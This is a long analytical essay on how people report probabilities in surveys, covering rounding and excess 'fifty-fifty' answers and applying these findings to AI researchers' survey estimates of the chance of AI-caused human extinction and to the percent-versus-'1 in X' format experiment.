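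A few "fifty-fifty" answers can distort an average badly. If 85 people out of 100 put the chance of a disaster at 2%, and the other 15 say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 50% = 9.2%, while the median is still 2%.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, tried to work out where the excess 50s belong by comparing answers to the same questions in the open format and on a scale. People who would have written "50" to mean "fifty-fifty" seemed to choose numbers anywhere on the scale. An analyst can therefore keep as many 50s as would fit the shape of the other answers and spread the rest evenly between 0 and 100. This corrects the shape of the distribution but not the average, because the spread-out answers still average 50. Dropping all the 50s would lower the average in the example, but in a real survey it would also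 discard answers from people who did mean one chance in two.

### Who says fifty, and about what

People who struggle with numbers say "50" more often, as Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) found in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*. How often people say it also depends on the event they are asked about. The Health and Retirement Study, which has questioned older Americans every two years since 1992, includes dozens of questions about the future that people answer with a percentage. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, counted the answers given from 2002 to 2014. For five of the questions, the table shows the percentage of answers of each kind, leaving out refusals and the remaining answers between 25 and 75.

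| Event | 50 | 0 or 100 | 10, 20, 80 or 90 | 5, 15, 85 or 95 | Other numbers below 25 or above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market rises within a year | 33.5 | 9.0 | 18.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| US economic depression within ten years | 23.4 | 14.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Respondent moves to a nursing home | 12.0 | 42.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Respondent's medical costs reach $8,000 next year | 7.9 | 26.0 | 32.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
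| Respondent leaves any inheritance | 5.3 | 76.3 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Respondents said "50" most often about the economy, which they could neither control nor know much about, and least often about their own inheritance. But 50 is a sensible estimate of the chance that the stock market will rise, and the table doesn't show who meant it as an estimate and who had no idea.

Asking people what they meant can help separate a 50 given as an estimate from a 50 that means "I don't know." For *Measuring risk perceptions* (2012), Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether their answer was a good estimate or they did not know. People who had said 50 were more likely than others to explain that they had no idea or that no one can know the chances. The answers of people who gave such explanations, whatever number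 they had chosen, matched their health less closely.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman later tested the effect of the answer format on a much larger sample. For *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), they asked 5,366 Dutch adults 18 questions about illness and death. Some typed a number, some clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%, and others clicked on the line and then refined their answer under a magnifier. Of the typed answers, 31% were 0, 50 or 100, compared with only 5% of those given on the line without the magnifier.

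Most of this difference in the 50s came from how the computer recorded the clicks. It stored them to two decimal places, so someone who aimed at the middle of the line and hit 49.8 did not count as answering 50. The line cut the share of 50s by 10 percentage points in the raw figures, but by only 4 points after rounding to whole numbers. The format therefore does matter, but it reduced the 50s less in this larger experiment than the disappearance of the blip in 1999 would suggest. The line helped people with low numeracy scores most. When typing, their share of answers of 0, 50 or 100 was 9 percentage points higher than that of people with high scores, and this gap almost disappeared on the line.

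### Heaping and how economists model it

The blip at 50 is the most visible case of heaping, but the table also shows heaping at other round numbers. On the question about a depression, respondents chose 10, 20, 80 or 90 about twenty times as often as all the numbers in the last column combined. In every wave of the study, more than four fifths of respondents never answered a question with a number from 1 to 4 or from 96 to 99.

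Economists usually treat such numbers as rounded, but a "10" looks the same whether the person rounds to tens, rounds to fives or means exactly 10. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Manski and Molinari proposed inferring each person's rounding habit from all their answers, then replacing each answer with the interval of beliefs that would round to it.

Suppose Anna answers four questions with 10, 20, 60 and 90, and Ben answers them with 5, 10, 60 and 85. Anna has used only multiples of ten, so the analyst assumes that she rounds to the nearest ten. Her "10" could stand for anything from 5% to 15%, a range whose top is three times its bottom. Ben uses multiples of five, so his "10" stands for 7.5% to 12.5%. If both had thought the chance was 14%, Ben would have said "15" and Anna would still have said "10".

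Giustinelli and her colleagues refined the method after finding that about half of respondents round less near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Someone who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85, for example, seems to round to fives at the ends and to tens in the middle. The refined method replaces that person's 5 with 2.5% to 7.5% and the 30 with 25% to 35%. It also requires at least two answers as evidence that someone rounds finely, whereas Manski and Molinari accepted one. This stricter rule can widen the intervals, which loses some information but reduces the risk of leaving out what the person believes.

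On questions about the general economy, their method classifies about half of respondents as rounding low and high answers to tens, a quarter as rounding them to fives, and 9% as using single percentage points. In the survey, people with more education and better scores on cognitive tests rounded less, but they still rounded. AI researchers may therefore also round less than the average respondent.

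Rounding distorts small probabilities the most. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5% has only two answers below 10%, 0% and 5%. Beliefs of 0.1% and 2% both become 0%, and beliefs of 3% and 7% both become 5%. Someone who rounds to the nearest 10% reports a belief of 4% as 0% and a belief of 6% as 10%. Two AI researchers who almost agree about the chance of extinction could therefore look like a sceptic and an alarmist.

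The intervals also depend on people rounding to the *nearest* number, which they may not do for extinction. A researcher who thinks the chance is 1% might refuse to say "0" because it sounds like "impossible". Her lowest answer would then be 5 if she rounds to fives or 10 if she rounds to tens, and neither answer's interval contains 1%.

Some people do have more precise beliefs than the ordinary scale lets them express. In a 2011 study, Bruine de Bruin and two colleagues asked people who had chosen an answer between 0% and 1% to choose again on an enlarged version of that range. Fewer then answered 0, and the new answers predicted their attitudes and reported behaviour better. But critics said an earlier scale, which showed the enlarged range from the start, pulled answers towards low numbers. A survey that offers AI researchers many tiny probabilities could likewise let them be more exact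 but also lower their answers.

### Why round numbers sound approximate

Listeners also treat round numbers as approximate. Someone told that a town is 100 kilometres away won't feel misled if the distance turns out to be 96, but would if they had been told "103 kilometres". The linguist Manfred Krifka argued in 2009 that listeners interpret a number on the coarsest scale that contains it. "Ten" is on the scale of tens, so it can mean "about ten", but "twelve" is only on a finer scale, so it sounds exact.

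Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose people's credences are spread evenly over whole percentages from 6 to 14, and half of them round to tens while the other half report exactly what they believe. All the rounders say "10", but only a ninth of the others do. So nine out of ten people who say "10" are rounding, while everyone who says "12" is being exact. A listener can conclude that "10" is probably approximate without any special theory about the speaker.

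*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of psychological research, notes that round numbers work much like the words "about" and "around". People also tend to use round numbers for the ends of a range. Forecasters predict 10–30 mm of rain, not 9–31 mm, and Hinton's range of 10% to 20% fits this pattern. A listener should treat the ends of such a range as approximate too.

People often give round numbers for reasons other than to show that they are unsure. *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern and Glas, 2025) reports on a survey of German households run by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The households divided 100% among possible rates of inflation, and 92% of them used only multiples of five. Asked for their main reason, 41% said that the rounded numbers were what they actually expected, 24% that they wanted to simplify, and only 14% that they were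 uncertain. Those 14% did not spread their probabilities over a wider range of inflation rates than the other households did.

These are people's own accounts of their motives, and "my actual expectations" could describe a vague belief as easily as a precise one. The task may also have encouraged rounding, since the numbers had to add up to 100. Still, the result fits poorly with the view that people choose round numbers to signal doubt. Dovern and Glas did find that households whose expectations were more uncertain overall rounded more, but they cite evidence that professional forecasters' rounded forecasts went with *less* uncertainty. One explanation is that forecasters who rely more on judgement both round more and are overconfident. An AI researcher's "10%" might resemble either the households' answers or the forecasters'.

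### Rounded answers still predict things

Survey probabilities are still useful despite heaping, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman list a good deal of evidence for this. The average chances of survival that people gave in the Health and Retirement Study were close to those in life tables, and individuals' answers predicted who would live. American teenagers' estimates of their chance of finishing high school by age 20 predicted whether they did. Teenage girls' estimates of the chance that they had chlamydia predicted their later test results, even after allowing for the risk factors they had reported. In the Dutch survey, people's estimates of their chance of catching flu without a vaccination were related to whether they got vaccinated in the next four months. Typed answers did nearly as well in such tests as answers on the line, despite their many 0s, 50s and 100s.

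This is a strong defence of asking for percentages in household surveys, and a reason not to treat every round number as meaningless. It is much weaker support for forecasts of extinction. People may be able to predict their own illnesses because they know how they live and how they feel, and a percentage lets them summarise that knowledge. Researchers know a lot about AI, but none of them has experience of extinction comparable to a smoker's years of coughing.

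The defence also doesn't show that people use the percentages as quantities. According to research that Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite, answers on a scale of probability words predict behaviour and outcomes about as well as numerical answers do. If researchers who say "20%" are more likely to change jobs over AI risk than those who say "2%", the numbers would be informative, but they might measure worry rather than probability.

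### From fifty to ten

Low round numbers have had much less scrutiny than 50, but some of them are uninformative too. Gouret's *What can we learn from the fifties?* (2015) uses an American survey in which people imagined investing $1,000 in a mutual fund. They first gave the lowest and highest values the investment might have a year later, and then the chances that it would be worth more than various amounts. Someone whose lowest value was $600, for instance, was asked the chance that it would be worth more than $500. The answer should be close to 100%, so an answer of 50 would show that the person had no stable belief to report.

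Gouret made deliberately weak assumptions about what people meant by "lowest" and "highest", and found that at least 65% of the answers of 50 carried no information. But 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers, and the rest were mainly other multiples of ten and five. His later paper, *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (2016), reports that most 50s and many other multiples of ten were very coarsely rounded.

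A "10" can be as uninformative as a "50", and methods that assume it always stands for 5% to 15% will miss this. But Gouret's test doesn't show how often a "10" is uninformative when someone is talking about a rare disaster. For most people in the survey, the first amount they had to judge was below the lowest value they had named, so the coherent answer was high. Anyone who answered "10" there contradicted their earlier answer, perhaps because they misread the question as asking about a fall *below* that amount, whereas a "10" for the chance of extinction contradicts nothing else the speaker has said.

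The analogy with "fifty-fifty" has other weak points. People already used "fifty-fifty" to mean they didn't know, and they carried that meaning into their survey answers. "Ten percent" has no such everyday meaning, even if Axios is right that it has acquired one inside AI laboratories. Someone with no idea could also say 50, so a person who says 10 has usually at least judged the event less likely than not. And the excess of 50s is largest among people who are bad with numbers, which AI researchers generally are not.

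The position of 10 on the scale supports the analogy with "fifty-fifty". For anyone who thinks in tens, it is the smallest number above zero, which makes it a natural way to say "unlikely, but not so unlikely that you can forget about it". A speaker could mean that without having compared 10% with 3% or 20%. This use would differ from "fifty-fifty" by conveying a judgement about the danger and not just ignorance, but the speaker would still be using the number as a phrase.

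The methods used to find out what people mean by "50%" would help to settle what they mean by "10%". In its 2008 wave, the Health and Retirement Study asked people who gave a 50% chance of a rise in share prices whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were simply unsure. It did not ask people who said 10%, and no published study seems to have asked a similar question of people who say "10%" about AI extinction. If most of them answered that no one can know the chances, their "10%" would look a lot like a "fifty-fifty" from someone who is unsure. An experiment that asked about extinction both in percent and as "1 in X" offers another test, since people who are only rounding to "10%" should stay roughly between 5% and 15% in the other format.

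## Surveys that asked AI researchers for the chance of extinction

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually rely on these surveys when they say how likely "AI researchers" think extinction is. The results also show how researchers use small percentages, because thousands of people answered a few questions whose wording varied slightly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

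In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 people (17%) took part. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Of the 20,066 email addresses it found, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher. Researchers from the two original conferences answered much like the whole group in 2023, so the wider invitation probably explains little of the change between surveys.

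In its 2023 invitation, AI Impacts described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. To keep the survey short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions. Everyone got a question about the long-run effects of AI and, near the end, one of three versions of a question about extinction. Half got the first version and a quarter got each of the others.

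### The wording and the answers

For the long-run question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided a probability of 100% among five kinds of outcome for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

All three versions of the extinction question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first, the cause was "future AI advances", and in the second it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first but added "within the next 100 years". Respondents could type in any number.

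| Question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) | People answering in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | 2,704 | 38% |
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 655 | 41% |

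The 2016 survey, which included only the long-run question, also had a median of 5%. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

Grace and colleagues write at one point that 41% to 51% of people put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at *greater* than 10%, but their chart is labelled "10% or higher". The label must be correct, because if 51% of people had given more than 10% on the second version, its median would have been above 10%.

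### Why the narrower event got the higher number

Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction; someone could also use it to engineer a virus. Anything that counts under the second version, which is about losing control, also counts under the first, so the second probability can't be larger. Yet the second version's median was twice the first's in both years.

No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but some difference could still be luck. In 2023 the standard deviation was 23 points for the first version and 26 for the second, so the standard error of the difference between the two means is

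√(23²/1321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points.

The means differ by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. The wording therefore probably raised people's answers, but it raised the mean by only a fifth.

The median doubled because of heaping. On the first version, at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, which leaves at most about 3% who answered anything in between. With so few answers in that gap, the median will nearly always be 5% or 10%, depending on whether the share answering 10% or more is below or above half. On the second version that share was 51%, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

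A larger change can also leave the median unchanged. On the long-run question, the share of people giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but the median stayed at 5%. About 58% gave at least 5% in 2023, so about 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and nearly all of them probably said exactly 5%.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also report the width of the range covered by the middle half of the answers. It was 19 percentage points for the first version, 29 for the second and 19.9 for the third. These widths would make sense if the quartiles, which are the two ends of that range, were round numbers, such as 1% and 20% for the first version, 1% and 30% for the second, and 0.1% and 20% for the third. If so, the upper quartile was at least twenty times the lower one in every version.

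The effect of the wording has two likely explanations. "Human inability to control" AI suggests how the disaster might happen, which may make it easier to imagine and so seem more likely. Some people may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI, a probability that could well be higher than the overall chance of extinction from AI. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right.

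### How well the answers fit together

Answers to the third version, which set a 100-year deadline, pass a similar test. Extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time, and the mean was 14.4% with the deadline and 16.2% without it.

A comparison between the extinction question and the long-run question is more worrying, because nearly everyone answered both. In 2023, the mean answer to the extinction question was about 16.6% across its three versions. In the long-run question, the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, although respondents were told to assume that machines would outperform humans at everything, which should make a catastrophe more likely. Both medians were 5%, which hides the gap. Some respondents may have thought that weaker AI could also cause extinction, or that permanent disempowerment would be bad but not extremely bad. The format probably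 mattered too, because dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds people of the good and neutral ones, whereas the extinction question mentions only the disaster.

Some respondents also had trouble giving probabilities in the timing questions. Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would reach various milestones within 10, 20 and 50 years, or for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. They discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 people because the probabilities fell for longer periods, although an event can't be less likely to happen within 20 years than within 10. Some of these people's answers added up to 100%, so they had probably divided 100% among the periods.

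Small changes in wording shifted the dates researchers predicted much more than their median estimates of the chance of extinction. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all human *tasks* better and more cheaply by 2047, but all human *occupations* only by 2116. The questions also differed in other ways, including the order in which respondents saw them, but Grace and colleagues had no explanation for the gap of nearly seventy years.

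Grace and colleagues consider the similar answers to the extinction questions robust evidence that most AI researchers thought the risk "nontrivial". That is a fair conclusion, but it supports reading the answers as judgments that the risk passes some threshold better than it supports reading them as estimates of its size. If most people use 5% or 10% to mean "small, but too large to ignore", they will give much the same answer to any question about AI and extinction. The medians would then be stable even if they didn't measure anyone's credence precisely.

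### The researchers who did not answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and critics suspect that those who did were unusually worried about AI. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that a response rate of 15% is normal or good for a survey of this kind. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers that recruited people in a similar way had a response rate of 4%.

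Grace first addresses the idea that unworried people quit when they saw the extinction questions. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In her worst case, the least worried 5% of people dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still a 5% chance of extinction.

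This defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of participants finished. If the missing 27% were all the least worried, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers, which may well have been below 5%. But the medians were the same in 2023, when hardly anyone dropped out, so the people who dropped out in 2022 probably didn't differ much from those who finished.

People could also have turned down the survey before answering any questions. The invitation did not mention risk, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so researchers could have looked up what to expect. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering a question. Grace points out that they could have seen at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction. She concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably keener than others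 to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given these impacts "very little" or "a little" thought. The survey's examples of these answers included "It has come up in conversation a few times". Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared extinction, so even if worried researchers were overrepresented, they did not produce the 5% median.

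The result also casts doubt on treating the 5% as a measured credence. Respondents who couldn't remember thinking about the subject had no settled belief to report and probably made up a number on the spot. Their median could have matched everyone else's because the danger is obvious enough to judge quickly, or because 5% is what people say when a question describes something terrible and fairly unlikely.

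People who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought had a higher median, 9%. Thinking about AI may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. The difference looks much greater in one of the paper's tables, where 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But in another table, the median answer to that question among those who had thought more is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered more than 10%. At least one of the tables must contain an error or describe a different group from the one on its label.

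Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women, people working in industry and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were all underrepresented among respondents by 30% to 40%. That probably did not distort the results much. Academics and people in industry gave the same median chance of extinction, and 59% of the highly cited researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. People who had studied in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and they gave a higher median chance of extinction, 10%, so their underrepresentation would have made researchers look slightly less worried.

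These checks can't show what the non-respondents believe, and a modest difference between them and the respondents would be enough to lower the median. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Since only 15% of the people AI Impacts reached responded, that is about 9% of everyone reached. The median for the whole group would be below the published 5% unless another 41% of the group, or about 48% of the non-respondents, would also have said "5%" or more. Grace argues that massive bias is unlikely, and she is probably right, but a gap of ten percentage points between respondents and non-respondents isn't massive.

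It would take much more bias to make the danger look negligible. If the lower quartile for the extinction question was 1%, as the figures in the preprint suggest, then three quarters of respondents gave at least 1%. By the same calculation, the median for the whole group would fall below 1% only if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents would have given at least 1%.

### What respondents meant by extinction

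Grace says one of the survey's serious limitations is that nobody knows which disasters the respondents had in mind. AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive, so the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Grace writes that some evidence suggests the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She accepts that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction", as many press accounts did, can mislead. If someone who answered "5%" put literal extinction at only 0.5%, such a summary would overstate that person's estimate tenfold, even though the answer was sincere and exact.

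This may help explain some of the respondents' other opinions. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster rate than the current one and 35% a slower one. Preferring faster progress is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in a 5% or 10% chance that everyone dies, though a respondent might think AI will also prevent other disasters, or that the danger doesn't depend on speed.

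70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but only 58% had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So at least 12% of respondents apparently wanted more safety research while putting the chance below 5%. We should expect this if their threshold for action is lower than 5%. But the survey's definition of safety research included work on making AI systems easier to understand, which people may support for reasons unrelated to extinction.

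### More recent figures, and other groups

Hanania reports higher numbers from a survey dated December 2024, which is probably AI Impacts' fourth. He gives the quartiles for "extinction or extreme disempowerment" as 1%, 10% and 25%. His summary doesn't exactly match any of the earlier questions. The median has not changed since 2022 if the figures are for the question about human inability to control AI, but it has doubled from 5% to 10% if they are for the question about future AI advances.

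Even a doubling of the median from 5% to 10% might reflect very little change in opinion. In 2023, 47% of researchers already gave at least 10% on the version of the question about future AI advances, so the median would reach 10% if another three or four in every hundred moved from "5" to "10". The share giving at least 10% would be a much better measure than the median of whether opinion had shifted.

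The answer also depends on which experts are asked. A 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, summarised by Grace and colleagues, found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 forecasting project, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave 0.38%. That project asked about extinction alone and set a deadline, so its figures should be lower than AI Impacts', but this may not explain the whole gap.

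People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. They know the arguments well, but many of them took up the work because they already thought the danger was great, so their median isn't representative of AI researchers in general.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports higher estimates from people at a Harvard University event, who answered a question adapted slightly from AI Impacts' first version. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median fell between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. They also picked from ranges instead of typing a number, so anyone who thought "fifty-fifty" and meant that they had no idea could have picked the middle one.

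## The same extinction question asked in percent and as "1 in X"

When researchers asked a group of college graduates for the percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. When they later asked the same people to fill in the X in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. If the 5% and 10% that AI researchers give in surveys depend as heavily on the form of the question, readers can't use those figures to judge how large the danger is.

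*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tournament that included the survey. For four months in 2022, specialists and superforecasters estimated the risk from various threats to humanity and tried, mostly without success, to change each other's minds. Their final median estimates for extinction caused by AI were the figures mentioned earlier, 3% for specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

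For comparison, the organisers asked the same questions of 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that finds study participants. The graduates' medians fell between those of the specialists and the superforecasters. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in a September 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#200*, that he at first wondered whether they had learned anything by asking the experts.

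In the follow-up, the graduates saw ten examples of known probabilities before answering. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
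| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

These gaps are nearly six orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *The Improbability Scale* proposes picturing such differences by rating an event as −log₁₀(*p*), where *p* is its probability. Rolling a seven with two dice rates 0.8, being struck by lightning within a year 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot 8.1. The graduates' median for AI went from 1.7 to 7.5. In a world of eight billion people, the first answer implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270.

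### The examples and the format

The organisers changed two things at once, so the result can't show whether the examples or the new format lowered the answers. Only two of the four possible combinations have a reported result for AI extinction:

| | No examples | Examples that include very rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | Not reported |
| "1 in X" | Not reported | 1 in 30 million |

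The graduates were also answering for the second time. People asked the same question again, now with a list of rare events, may take this as a hint that their first answer was too high. Karger mentions no comparison group that answered the percentage question both times.

Readers argued about the cause in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's results post, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One commenter blamed the format, arguing that people are used to seeing percentages for things like elections, where the chance is usually between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" for things like lotteries. A 0.1% chance of extinction therefore sounds low to them and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, though the two are equal. The commenter suspected that some people only want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and pick whatever number conveys that in the format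 they are given.

Another commenter thought the examples mattered more than the format, and proposed an experiment. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would see only fairly common events as "1 in X", such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. Only the first group should give tiny probabilities if the examples lowered the answers, and only the second should if the format did. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

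The examples could have worked by *anchoring*, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. A further follow-up, in which the organisers removed the rarest examples, gives some evidence for this. Karger said that several people chose the lowest number still on the list. He thought they might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case they were using the lowest number as a phrase meaning "very low", as the marker reading would predict. It is unclear how many people Karger meant by "several", which could be five or two hundred.

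Examples can also help people think. In the same interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that fatal stings must be more common than fatal lightning strikes and moved to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to 1.4. One person's guess is weak evidence, but it shows that an example of a rare event can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Rodriguez could compare the two risks because she knew something about allergies and storms, whereas the graduates had no comparable way to work out whether extinction is more or less likely than a newborn becoming president.

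The format itself affects answers at the low end, since few people would think of typing 0.0000033%, the percentage equivalent of 1 in 30 million. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for chances below 1% for this reason, but also warns that readers can mistake a larger X for a larger chance. Some graduates may have typed a huge number to express a huge risk. Most probably did not, because the median X was larger for AI than for all causes combined, and extinction from AI can't be the more likely of the two.

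A third possibility is that the examples reminded people how rare an event can be. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. The percentage question may have inflated the graduates' answers this way. But the follow-up drew just as much attention to extinction, so this explanation works only if the examples cancelled the effect.

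### Grace's reply

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace considers whether the AI researchers in her surveys might also say "5%" when they mean 0.01% or 0.000001%. She thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, and she finds it hard to see how they would get to 5. She would not be surprised if many of the 0s and 1s in her data stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

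The collapse of the graduates' medians from 2% and 5% doesn't refute this, because a median can collapse even if nearly everyone behaves as Grace expects. Suppose 49 out of 100 people enter 0 or 1 because they consider extinction almost impossible, and 51 enter 5. The median is 5%. In the follow-up, the 49 type "1 in 15 million", which they may have meant all along, and two of the others join them. The median falls to 1 in 15 million, although 49 of the 51 people who said 5% still mean it. Only comparing each person's two answers would show how many really went from 5% to almost nothing.

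Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as someone who gave a fairly high number for a low risk. Khan said on a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction. By Karger's paraphrase, the interviewer asked whether she put the chance at zero, and she replied that it was not zero, maybe 15%. Karger takes this as a sign that very smart people can be miscalibrated about unlikely events. But Khan may have believed the 15% and considered it optimistic compared with the numbers she was hearing from others.

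Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that only 7 of 163 tournament forecasters gave AI extinction a chance of exactly 0. They could enter decimals, so someone with a tiny credence didn't have to choose between 0% and 1%. It would be useful to know how many AI researchers felt free to enter decimals too.

Grace next considers the researchers who gave higher numbers. If "5%" means less than 1%, she asks, what do "10%" and "50%" mean? She argues that it would be strange if all these people meant minuscule probabilities, and also strange if many researchers really believed the risk was above 10% but hardly any believed it was around 5%.

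The first half of this argument is convincing. The second is weaker because researchers could be divided into a worried camp and a dismissive one, with few people in between. On the 2023 question about future AI advances, at least half of respondents answered 5% or less. If all of them had meant one in a million, the true median would be one in a million, but the mean would fall from 16.2% by less than 3 percentage points, because high answers account for most of it. Grace's argument therefore supports the mean, and the finding that nearly half of researchers gave at least 10%, much better than it supports the commonly quoted median of 5%.

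In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked about the chance of human extinction within 50 years. Across the studies, the median answer ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a factor of 100,000, but the mean stayed between 11% and 18%. In every study, at least 11% of people gave extinction a chance of 50% or more, which kept the mean high even when the median was tiny.

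Grace also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI should give lower numbers, since they would have come across such examples by now. They give similar or somewhat higher numbers, which is some evidence that thinking about AI doesn't make estimates fall sharply. But people can read about AI for years without comparing the chance of extinction to that of a lightning strike, and much of what they read gives the risk as a percentage.

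Grace says the effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows. She adds that even if it were common among people with a lot of quantitative training, someone would still have to show that the lower answers were more reliable.

### Experts and later tests

No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment with AI researchers or superforecasters yet. Karger said in 2024 that his team had not tried it on either group but might do so. An employee of the institute, speaking personally in the comments on the tournament results, expected the effect to be smaller in both groups because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are better at converting between percentages and odds.

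A commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still be enormous. If the change lowered the superforecasters' median by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the medians would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. The figure people quote to show that experts take the risk seriously would instead suggest that the risk is negligible. The employee's guess is plausible, but mathematical expertise may help less than one would hope. In an early experiment, university faculty in mathematics, statistics and psychology overestimated low probabilities, as students did.

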